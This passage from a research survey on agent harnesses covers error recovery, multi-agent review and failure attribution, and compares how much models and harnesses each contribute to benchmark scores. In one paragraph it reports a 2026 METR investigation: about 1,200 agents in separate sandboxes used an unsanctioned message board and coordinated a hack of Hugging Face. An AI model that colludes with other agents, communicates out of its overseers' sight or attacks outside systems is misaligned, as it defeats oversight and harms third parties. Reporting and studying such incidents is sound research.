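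Xiao and colleagues also used the paired outcomes to teach a harness when to refresh. Three small statistical models estimate the probability that the last observation was faulty, the probability p₀ that the task will succeed without a refresh, and the probability p₁ that it will succeed with one. From these the harness computes a rescue score and a harm score:

rescue score = (1 − p₀)p₁

harm score = p₀(1 − p₁)

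The harness refreshes only if a fault seems likely, failure is a real possibility and the rescue score is at least twice the harm score. Across 300 test runs, this raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, a gain of 3.00 points (interval 0.67 to 5.67), with 11 rescues and 2 harms. The harness never interrupted a run whose observations were correct. A simpler rule, which refreshed about as often but only looked for signs of a fault, gained 2.00 points, and the data don't clearly show which rule is better. Under both rules, the harness chose the response without calling the language model.

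### When added machinery doesn't help

Other additions to a harness can also do harm. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models in two harnesses, a plain loop and the same loop with a scratchpad. The model could write notes to the scratchpad, and the harness put all the notes into the prompt at every step. The notes were meant to help the agent keep track of its work.

On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the scratchpad helped none of the ten models. Kimi K2.5's average score, which gives credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, although each group includes a model whose score fell by 0.03. They suggest that writing notes used up steps and that the growing scratchpad took up space in the context. Their harness limited each run to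 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens, which would make both problems worse.

This is evidence against one simple kind of memory. AgentRewind's result fell from 87.8% to 51.2% without its notes, but those notes replaced a discarded part of the run, whereas the scratchpad was added to a history the model already had.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried a safety reviewer, a small language model that blocked any action it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1% with the reviewer added.

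### The claim that recovery belongs to the controller

Many researchers nevertheless expect the harness to become more important. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that success on long tasks increasingly depends less on the model and more on the harness, citing how failures are caught and how much effort the system puts into fixing its mistakes. The survey bases this partly on the size of the literature, with 584 papers on execution and recovery, but a count of papers doesn't show what makes agents succeed. Its conclusion is better read as an informed judgement than as a result, because the survey also lists the division of long-task ability between model and harness as an open measurement problem.

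Zhang and colleagues give a stronger argument, taken from control theory. An open-loop device acts without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop system measures the result and adjusts, as a thermostat does when it switches the heater on and off according to the temperature. Applied to an agent, the argument runs:

1. The model receives only the part of the state that the harness puts into its context.
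2. It keeps nothing between calls except what the harness gives back to it.
3. It can correct itself only through the feedback that the harness supplies.
4. So the model is an open-loop policy, the harness is the controller, and error recovery is a property of the controller.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model makes fewer errors, but they hold that upgrading the model doesn't improve the response to an error.

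The premises are largely right, and the conclusion holds for event 1, where the model played no part in the repair.

The conclusion doesn't follow for event 2. The premises show that the repair requires feedback from the harness, but the model must still interpret that feedback and act on it. A thermostat also becomes an open-loop device when its thermometer is disconnected, but that doesn't make the connection responsible for temperature control. The controller turns the temperature reading into a decision to switch the heater. In event 2, the harness delivered the feedback and the model decided how to act on it.

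One of the measures that Zhang and colleagues propose has the same gap. They define control lag as

τ = t_c − t_d,

where t_d is the step at which the harness detects a fault and t_c is the step at which the corrective signal reaches the model. (This τ is unrelated to the effect of a refresh above.) A short lag is certainly useful, because the model spends fewer steps building on a mistake. But the clock stops when the message arrives. The model may then fix the patch, submit the same patch again or give up, and the lag is the same in all three cases. Their own reading of the logs leaves this part to the model: the fullest harness produced "corrective observations that the same base model can act on".

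Several results count against the claim that upgrading the model doesn't change how an agent responds to errors. Li and Cai's training raised an agent's correction rate in an unchanged harness. In Dokme and colleagues' scripted tasks, a notice of the error hardly helped on its own. The AgentRewind results also suggest that models differ: with the same rewind layer, the net gain over continuing equaled about two-thirds of the tasks GPT-5.4 had been failing, but only about a quarter of those GPT-5.4 mini had been failing. This comparison is weaker evidence because the smaller model may have lacked the skill to finish some tasks from any checkpoint.

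A narrower version of the controller argument survives these objections. Zhang and colleagues limit their main thesis to long tasks and to models of similar ability. Such models may use a corrective signal about equally well, in which case most of the difference in recovery between two agents would come from their harnesses. Their grid of three models and three harnesses is one attempt to test this.

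Designers can also move the decision to recover between the harness and the model. The most complete of Zhang and colleagues' harnesses rolls back when its detector finds a loop, and a better model wouldn't change that rule. AgentRewind gives the model a tool that does much the same thing, so a better model may roll back sooner, choose a better checkpoint or write a more useful note.

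## Recovery spread across several agents

A designer can also give the decision to another agent, as in event 3 of the coding run. One agent, the author, had written both patches. What followed took four steps:

1. The second patch passed the tests, so the harness started a reviewer and gave it the task, the patch and the test output. The reviewer had no record of how the author had arrived at the patch.
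2. The reviewer rejected the patch, which just returned the expected value, and gave this as the reason.
3. The rejection went to the orchestrator, the component that decides which agent acts next. Here the orchestrator was a fixed rule, and it restored the checkpoint from before the first patch. In other systems it is another language model.
4. The orchestrator added the reviewer's reason to the author's restored context, and the author wrote a third patch.

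The rollback had removed both earlier patches from the author's context, so without the reviewer's reason, the author might have written the same patches again. The author wrote the third patch, but it differed from the second because of the reviewer.

### An audit after every subtask

In event 3 the review came once, at the end. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews the work after every subtask. The system divides a long task among three roles, and an existing agent product such as Claude Code or Codex can fill any of them.

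| Role | What it receives | Access to the computer | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The task, the task state and all audit reports | None | A contract for one subtask, or a decision to stop or ask the user |
| Executor | The task, the task state, the contract and the audit reports it cites | Can change files and applications | A report of what it did |
| Auditor | The same as the executor, plus the executor's report | Can inspect the work but not change it | An audit report |

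The task state is a written record of requirements, files produced and facts about the environment, each with a status such as pending or completed. The harness discards the executor's conversation after every round, so only this record and the audit reports carry over.

In round i, the executor works under the contract c_i and returns a report o_i. The auditor inspects the result and returns an audit report v_i. The manager then produces

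(S_{i+1}, q_{i+1}, c_{i+1}) = Φ(T, S_i, V_i),

where T is the original task, S_i the task state and V_i all the audit reports up to and including v_i. The decision q_{i+1} is to continue, to finish, to declare the task blocked or to ask the user, and c_{i+1} is the next contract, if there is one. The executor's report o_i does not appear on the right-hand side. An executor can claim to have finished, but the claim reaches the manager only through the auditor, which has to check it against the actual files and screens.

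One test task called for screenshots of a faulty data pipeline. An executor saved the wrong view under the file name of the required one. The auditor rejected the screenshot, the manager wrote a contract for a new one, and an executor with none of the earlier conversation in its context captured the right view.

The table below gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed with and without the three roles:

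| Benchmark | Without | With | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (114 tasks that mix desktop and command-line work) | 51.8 | 80.7 | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 69.7 | 77.2 | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (108 desktop tasks) | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

The OSWorld comparison is a poor test of auditing, because the ordinary agent worked only through the desktop, while the three-role agent also had a command line. On the other two benchmarks, both agents ran on Claude Code. Extra computation might explain some of the gain on WeaveBench, but not the gain on Terminal-Bench, where the three-role agent used fewer tokens.

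Ma, Huang and colleagues did not run the system without the auditor, so the gains might come from the written task state or from the short, fresh contexts. One of their examples supports this possibility. The task was to apply heading styles through a word processor, and the ordinary agent scored zero because it edited the file's code directly. In LongHorizon-Harness, the executor used the word processor as required, and the score rose to 0.89. The auditor confirmed that all 15 headings were right and found nothing to correct. Auditing used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, so it would be worth testing the system without it.

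The system also did worse on some tasks. With Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the OSWorld tasks, the number completed rose from 7 to 12. Individual scores show eight tasks rescued and three harmed, two of which fell from full marks to zero. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since they come from separate runs rather than two branches of the same run. But reviewers can spoil correct work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of forecasting agents in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

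### Why credit is hard to assign

In the main experiments, Qwen 3.7-Plus filled all three roles, so when the auditor rejected the screenshot, the model was in one sense correcting its own mistake. But the auditor's context left out the executor's reasoning, which can change what a model detects.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested whether models correct an error more often when it seems to come from elsewhere. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) summarize it in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the experiment presented identically worded wrong claims in maths and logic problems either as the model's own earlier thought or as something from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were attributed to one of these other sources. The weights could already detect these errors,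 and changing the label led the models to use that ability. A pipeline that hands an author's work to a reviewer makes a similar change, so recovery there depends on both the weights and the pipeline.

The goal may also be spread across agents. LongHorizon-Harness gives every role the whole task, but a designer could tell the author in the coding run only to make the failing test pass, and the reviewer only to reject patches that imitate the expected output. Neither agent's context would then include the developer's full goal of a program that works, and the orchestrator's rule wouldn't include any of it.

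Event 3 also doesn't fit measures designed for a single agent. Li and Cai's correction rate counts the wrong steps that an agent later corrects. In event 3, the reviewer detected the fault in the previous patch but wrote no code, and the author wrote the correct patch but never detected the fault. A researcher would need another rule to decide which agent's score should rise.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

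Most research on this problem starts from failures and tries to identify which part of the system caused them. Cemri and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which lists 14 failure modes. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 logs from seven agent frameworks and groups the modes into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents and failures to verify the work. If the reviewer in event 3 had accepted the second patch, that would have been a verification failure.

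Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone won't remove all these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their reason, which is that even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organization. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the failure labels come from reading finished logs. MAST also describes a run as a whole, without naming the agent or the step at fault.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out to name both. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems, on which three experts spent about 84 hours in total. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t replaced by a correct one and the later actions adjusted to match. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

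Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several pairs qualify, the earliest gets the blame. Suppose again that the reviewer in event 3 had accepted the bad patch. Either a correct patch from the author or a correct verdict from the reviewer would have saved the run. The author gets the blame because the author acted first, and the same is true whenever a reviewer misses an author's error.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three ways of searching them. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step where the error occurred was right in 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged over the same two groups of systems, would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the best methods beat chance by a wide margin for agents but only slightly for steps.

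Those results are from 2025, and later work has improved on them. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained for the purpose, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Models also do better on easier questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model judged whether the agent or the task itself was at fault when a software task failed. When the judge could run code and tests, its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.833, not far below the 0.929 among the humans.

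Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the experts' labels uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In five of the uncertain cases, the problem lay in coordination between agents. In one of these, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

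Experts also disagree when they work separately. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that caused failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by just one. The choice often depended on what the expert thought the agents should have done. For example, an expert who expected a web search first would fault a step that another expert accepted as a reasonable start on the code.

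In and colleagues argue that models had seemed bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They had each model name the faulty steps in every log three times, then ranked the steps by how many of the three answers included them. These rankings generally matched the experts' votes far better than chance. Their criticism of the benchmarks is fair, but naming several possible faulty steps is easier than naming a single one, so their result doesn't invalidate the low scores on Who&When.

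### Testing blame by running the task again

DoVer tests suspected causes of failure by changing the suspected step and continuing the run, since a log alone can't show whether the change would have altered the outcome. It divides the log of a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and prompts a model to suggest the faulty step in each attempt. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instructions at that step and runs the system from there. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and specialist agents, this turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the suggested faults.

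DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so a successful edit shows that a different instruction would have been enough. The orchestrator may not have been at fault, because a clearer instruction can work around a weakness in the agent that receives it.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes having the agent retry a step without giving it a better instruction. The method keeps the run fixed up to that step, has the same model choose again, and continues to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often the bad outcome returns. Because every later step also changes, an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

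Some failures need two mistakes, as when an author writes a bad patch and a reviewer accepts it. For these, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages what each step adds when the other steps are fixed or free to change. Suppose that on a fresh attempt the author would write such a patch with probability a, and the reviewer would accept one with probability b. The bad patch then gets through with probability

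- ab if both agents choose again,
- b if only the reviewer does,
- a if only the author does,
- 1 if neither does.

The shares of the blame are

φ_author = ½[(b − ab) + (1 − a)]

φ_reviewer = ½[(a − ab) + (1 − b)].

If a and b are both 0.3, each agent's share is 0.455. This matches one of Shah's tests, in which the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45. If the author makes the mistake half the time but the reviewer misses one bad patch in ten, the author's share is 0.275 and the reviewer's is 0.675. The reviewer gets more of the blame because a second review would probably have caught the patch. Under the earliest-error rule in Who&When, the author would still get the blame.

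Shah tested the method only on two small artificial models with known causes, so there is no accuracy figure for real agents. *Who&When Pro* provides a larger set of known causes, with 12,326 failed runs. It replays successful runs up to a certain point and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. The labels are therefore much more reliable than an expert's reading of a log, although planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

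Any method that reruns part of a task also relies on an accurate copy of the task's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed these methods and found none that reported measuring how faithfully it restored a run. In their own test, which used no language model, they compared restored copies with the original run at 24 points. The copies had identical digital fingerprints, but they behaved differently from the original at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so it is unclear how much such faults distort attribution in practice.

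Experimenters could also use replay to assign credit for a recovery. They could take a successful run like the one in event 3, replace the reviewer's rejection with an approval, and see how often the agents still produced a working patch. Who&When and *Who&When Pro* contain only failed runs, so neither has labelled recoveries to test this method against.

### Coordination that nobody designed

These methods work best when the investigator knows which agents took part and how they communicated. LongHorizon-Harness makes this easy because its designers decided what passes between the roles and the harness keeps the audit reports. MAST also came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that agents with private contexts fail in additional ways, for example when one agent has an ability that the others never discover.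 If agents communicate through a channel that the designers don't know about, even a perfect checkpoint of one agent omits part of what caused that agent's next step.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared the work of recovery and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. Each model call produced only one agent's next step, and the orchestration code described agents working separately, so neither shows how the agents acted as a group.

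## Measuring how much the model and the harness each contribute

Replaying a single run can show which step changed its outcome. To measure how much the model and the harness each contribute across many tasks, researchers use a crossed design, running every model under every harness on the same tasks. Comparing one model's scores under different harnesses shows the harness's effect, and comparing different models under one harness shows the model's effect.

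Let B(M, H) be the score of model M under harness H, usually the percentage of tasks completed. The score splits into four parts:

B(M, H) = μ + α_M + β_H + γ_MH

- μ is the average of all the scores in the grid.
- α_M is the distance between μ and the model's average over all the harnesses.
- β_H is the distance between μ and the harness's average over all the models.
- γ_MH, the interaction, is whatever is left. It is positive when a pairing does better than the two averages predict.

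If every pairing counts equally, the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from μ) splits in the same way:

Var(B) = Var(α) + Var(β) + Var(γ).

### Three models under three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 under their minimal, improved and full coding harnesses. The tasks were 100 of the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and each pairing attempted all 100 twice. The table gives the average percentage solved, with variances in squared percentage points:

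| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 13.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 12.17 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 29.56 |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | |

The last column averages 18.48 and the bottom row averages 2.37. Their ratio, 7.80, is the paper's headline result and supports its thesis that harness choice often matters more than model choice on long tasks.

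*MedicalHarness* proves that both averages include the interaction between harness and model, so neither quite isolates the effect of one or the other. Separating out the interaction gives 16.67 for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction, or about 88%, 3% and 10% of the total. For example, the averages predict a score of 63.2 for GLM-5.1 under the full harness, and the actual score was 65.5, so the interaction for that pairing is the difference, +2.3 points.

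Zhang and colleagues add the interaction to the harness's share when they state their thesis. It could equally go to the model's share, since it depends on both. The choice hardly matters in this grid because the interaction is small.

They also counted ranking reversals, cases where the better of two models under one harness was the worse under another. They found six in nine comparisons, the most a grid of this size allows, because any two models must finish in the same order under at least two of the three harnesses. Six is also not far above the 4.5 reversals expected if a coin toss had decided the order each time. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is a single task in one of the two runs.

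*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a larger reversal when it tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules under five harnesses. One model ranked first, at 93.6%, when the harness included a reviewer, and last, at 82.1%, when it could reach the rules only by searching for them. However, the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap and the test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, so even this result is only suggestive.

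### What the ratio of 7.80 depends on

Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar ability using harnesses that differed widely. On the leaderboard they used for selection, the three models had coding scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. The minimal harness had no retries, context compression or output checks, while the full one had all three. Both choices raise the ratio. Using similar models fits the thesis, which covers only comparable models, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio is universal. But the wide gap between harnesses matters to anyone choosing between two reasonable ones. Moving from the improved to the full harness raised GLM-5.1 by 9 points, GPT-5.4 by 5 and Kimi K2.6 by only 1.5.

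*Harness-Bench* makes it possible to see how much the choice of models matters. It includes scores for ten models under seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. Applying the same formula to those scores gives:

| Models included | Average harness variance | Average model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.55 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 4.8 | 15.0 | 0.32 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.96 |

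The harness and the model matter about equally when the two weakest models are removed, but the model matters more when either or both are included. None of the three ratios is near 7.80, though all three come from the same tasks and the same seven harnesses.

Other studies with a wide range of models found similar results. In *MedicalHarness*, which crossed five models with five harnesses and repeated everything three times, the harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variance. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. A variance share therefore describes the models and harnesses in a study and can't show how much of agent performance comes from the harness in general.

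Chance also affects the scores. A pass rate of 58% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 5 points, which is roughly how far the score might move on another sample of similar tasks. Comparisons within the grid are more precise because every pairing was tested on the same tasks, but if two pairings disagree on 20 tasks out of 100, the difference between them still has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The models were never more than 5 points apart under one harness, so these results can't establish that any model is better than another. The evidence for a harness effect is stronger, because the best and worst harnesses were 8.5 to 13 points apart and the full harness came first with all three models.

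Much of the model variance of 2.37 may therefore be noise, and dividing by such a small, noisy number makes the ratio unstable. The two runs give ratios of 8.72 and 6.76 when calculated separately. The gap between those ratios may still understate the noise, because each pairing's two scores differ by at most one point, while *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points.

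### Studies that swapped the harness

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models under different harnesses, already showed large harness effects in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a shortened SWE-bench Verified under SWE-Agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34% under a generalist harness. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

Two later studies also support a large role for the harness. *How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the effects of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that choosing the best harness helps about as much as choosing the best model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions in advance and ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web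 browsing and file reading. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a plain loop and 84% in a design with a planner, an actor and a rater.

Three other studies found small average differences between harnesses. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on private coding tasks, each under its vendor's harness and a neutral one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source harnesses on two models. Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

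| Study | Design | Difference when only the harness changes, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Two harnesses, several models | 34 to 48 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 harnesses × 3 models, 100 tasks, two runs | 8.5 to 13.0 |
| *How good is your harness?* | Statistical separation of effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Best harness gains about as much as best model |
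| Starace | 3 × 5, 139 questions, three attempts | 4 to 23; for Opus on harder questions, 14.0 (6.2 to 22.1), or 28 without attempts spoiled by a provider fault |
| *Harness-Bench* | 7 × 10, 274 general tasks, one run | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B |
| Arjmandi | 2 harnesses for each of 2 models, 80 tasks, two runs | −1.25 (−10.0 to 7.5) for Opus; +1.25 (−4.4 to 6.9) for GPT-5.5 |
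| Vats and Golev | 3 × 2, 50 tasks, one run | 0 to 8; the largest is −8.0 (−18.0 to 0.0) |
| Liu and Han | 3 × 7 on 45 hard tasks, 3 × 4 on up to 445 others, with reruns | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent, average of four models: +0.2 (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2) |

Some of the figures are gaps between the best and worst of several harnesses. Such a gap can't be negative, and it tends to grow as a study adds harnesses, even if they are all equally good. Arjmandi's figures compare two harnesses chosen beforehand, so chance can raise or lower them.

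Small differences with wide intervals don't show that harnesses are equivalent. Arjmandi acknowledges this, and his interval for Opus includes a 10-point advantage for the neutral harness. Vats and Golev found gaps of 4 to 10 points between their two models, so with 50 tasks they couldn't rank model and harness by importance. They did find a fortyfold difference in tokens used per solved task.

Liu and Han provide the strongest evidence against a general harness effect, because they also reran agents with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as swapping the harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. Their results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set show why reruns matter. The three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a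 statistically significant gap. Over the two runs together, no difference was significant.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because some studies compare a bare harness with a mature one, which can show a large effect, while others compare mature products that share many features. Two finished products may both retry failed requests and compress a long history, so comparing them measures only how their designs differ, not what either adds to a model with no such help. Harnesses could therefore do much of the recovery even when the gap between two good ones is small.

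But mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a single command-line tool and no context management, and it still kept up with Claude Code in Liu and Han's study, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the minimal harness's results in Zhang and colleagues' study. The limits on each run may explain the difference, because a harness that wastes steps does little damage when it has plenty of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps, and their logs show that the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps or lost track of relevant information. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task.

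*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) supports this. It compared two configurations of one harness, using the same model, with only 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per attempt. The first kept the whole conversation in order and solved 43 of 169 tasks. The second solved 72 by shortening old tool results as the context filled up and responding to repeated or stalled work.

A poor fit between harness and benchmark can also produce a large gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 73.4% with a full adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, but only 19.1% with a minimal one. The model and the main design of the harness were the same, so most of that gap came from the adapter. Starace's 28-point gap reflects different tools as well as different ways of organizing the work. The plain loop had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page,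 while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

An average can also hide opposite effects. With Opus 4.8, Arjmandi found that Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than the neutral one on 61 repository tasks (interval −17.2 to −0.8) and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest tasks (2.6 to 44.7). The average weighted by number of tasks is −1.25 points. He chose this split after seeing the data, so the difference between task types needs a new test. He also oversampled tasks on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in an earlier run, which made up 30% of his set but 9% of the original pool.

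*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also finds that, across leaderboards, model-task and scaffold-task interactions are larger than the average effects of models or scaffolds. Much of what a study reports as a harness effect may therefore come from its mix of tasks.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

If stronger models needed less help, the harness effect would shrink as models improved, and the disagreement would partly resolve itself. *Harness-Bench* gives this some support, because models with higher average scores varied less across its seven harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). Part of that correlation is automatic, though, since a model that scores very low under one or two harnesses gets both a lower average and a larger spread. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored between 58 and 65 under five of the harnesses but 34 under Nanobot and 26 under Goose. Without Qwen,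 the correlation is −0.67. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still varied by 9 points across harnesses in how often it earned full credit.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but his results went against this. The size of the scaffold effect clearly differed between models, but on the harder questions it was largest for Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test. Opus may have been able to use a plan and a critique that a weaker model would have wasted. On the easier questions, excluding spoiled attempts, the effect did shrink as Anthropic's models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus.

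The same model can also be more sensitive to the harness in one study than in another. GLM-5.1 was the most sensitive of the three models in Zhang and colleagues' grid, with a range of 13 points. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages, its score varied by less than 1 point across four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every harness.

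No general rule fits all of these results. A harness feature helps when the model would otherwise get something wrong and can act on the help, and both conditions depend on the task. Training probably matters too, since a model trained in one harness may do worse in another. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, found that both GPT models did much better in Codex on one task, while two Claude models and Kimi gained little from their own vendors' harnesses. Sensitivity to the harness had seemed to increase with capability, but that pattern disappeared once these results were included.

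### Why pass rates do not isolate recovery

All these studies measure whether an agent finished the task. An agent can finish more tasks because it recovers from more errors or because it makes fewer. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, moving from the minimal to the improved harness mainly prevented problems, with fewer malformed replies, less repeated exploration and smaller patches. Moving to the full harness mainly added checks and recovery. Both changes raised the pass rate, and the variance decomposition attributes both gains to the harness.

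In *MedicalHarness*, harnesses usually differed more in how often they got the model to produce any answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered. Getting the model to answer more often is a contribution from the harness, but it isn't necessarily error recovery.

Sometimes a difference in pass rate can be traced to a particular recovery mechanism. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode's pass rate with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two harnesses. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its runs ended at that point, 33 of them in failure. Liu and Han then raised the limit and reran 73 tasks on which a reply had reached it. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076), which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash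 on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so a missing recovery feature is weak evidence of how well a harness performs overall.

Grouping tasks by what they require gives a closer measure of each one's contribution to recovery. *Harness-Bench* tags 71 tasks as needing recovery. With Gemma-4-31B, OpenCode beat Goose by 16.0 points on these tasks and by 3.3 on the rest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, OpenCode trailed Goose by 3.8 points on the recovery tasks. But the tag describes what a task requires, not what went wrong in a given run, so two harnesses may have faced quite different errors on the same task.

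Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the recovery rate

RR(k) = P(the run is making progress again within k steps | a detected anomaly),

where an anomaly is a tool error, a malformed reply, a failed check or a rejected patch. They recommend reporting it for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10, because some agents recover slowly but in the end do recover. They did not measure it on their own grid.

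RR(k) improves on a pass rate, but it is hard to compare across harnesses. It counts only detected anomalies, so adding a detector changes which errors are in the denominator. A harness could have a high recovery rate because it flags many trivial problems, and any serious errors it missed wouldn't lower the rate. The measure also needs a rule for what counts as progress. In event 2 of the coding run, the second patch passed the tests and would probably count as a recovery, although the reviewer then rejected it.

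Starace's recovery figures are also hard to attribute to the harness alone. Among attempts at the harder questions that had at least one tool error, an average of 38% still ended in a correct answer in the plain loop, compared with 57% with the planner, actor and rater, and 51% with a planner followed by an executor. But the plain loop also made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the others, and used a different browsing tool. Its errors may have been harder to repair, or may have occurred on harder questions. Starace doesn't claim to know what caused the differences.

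### Injecting the same fault

To compare recovery fairly, an experimenter has to expose every agent to the same fault. But according to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), none of eight widely used agent benchmarks controls the type of fault, how long it lasts and whether another route to the goal exists.

Some newer tests inject faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) changes the results that tools return, using 12 kinds of fault with ten runs each. A Gemini model passed 96 of the 120 runs under each of two loops, while the other models ranged from 77 to 105. This suggests that the model mattered more than the loop, but the loops differed in how the model called its tools, not in whether they contained recovery code. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also injects tool faults, with two models and two agent designs. Each tool call has some chance of a fault, so an agent that makes more calls meets more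 faults.

A test that separated the two contributions to recovery could work as follows:

1. Choose tasks that a weaker and a stronger model both usually complete when nothing goes wrong. Otherwise a failure may only show that the task was too hard.
2. Save the state of a run just before a tool call and start every test run from a copy. Both models then continue from the same history.
3. Make that call fail in the same way every time, and for the same number of attempts.
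4. Run both models with the harness's recovery code on and off, keeping its tools, context rules and limits the same.
5. Repeat all four combinations without the fault, to see whether the recovery code spoils runs that needed no help.
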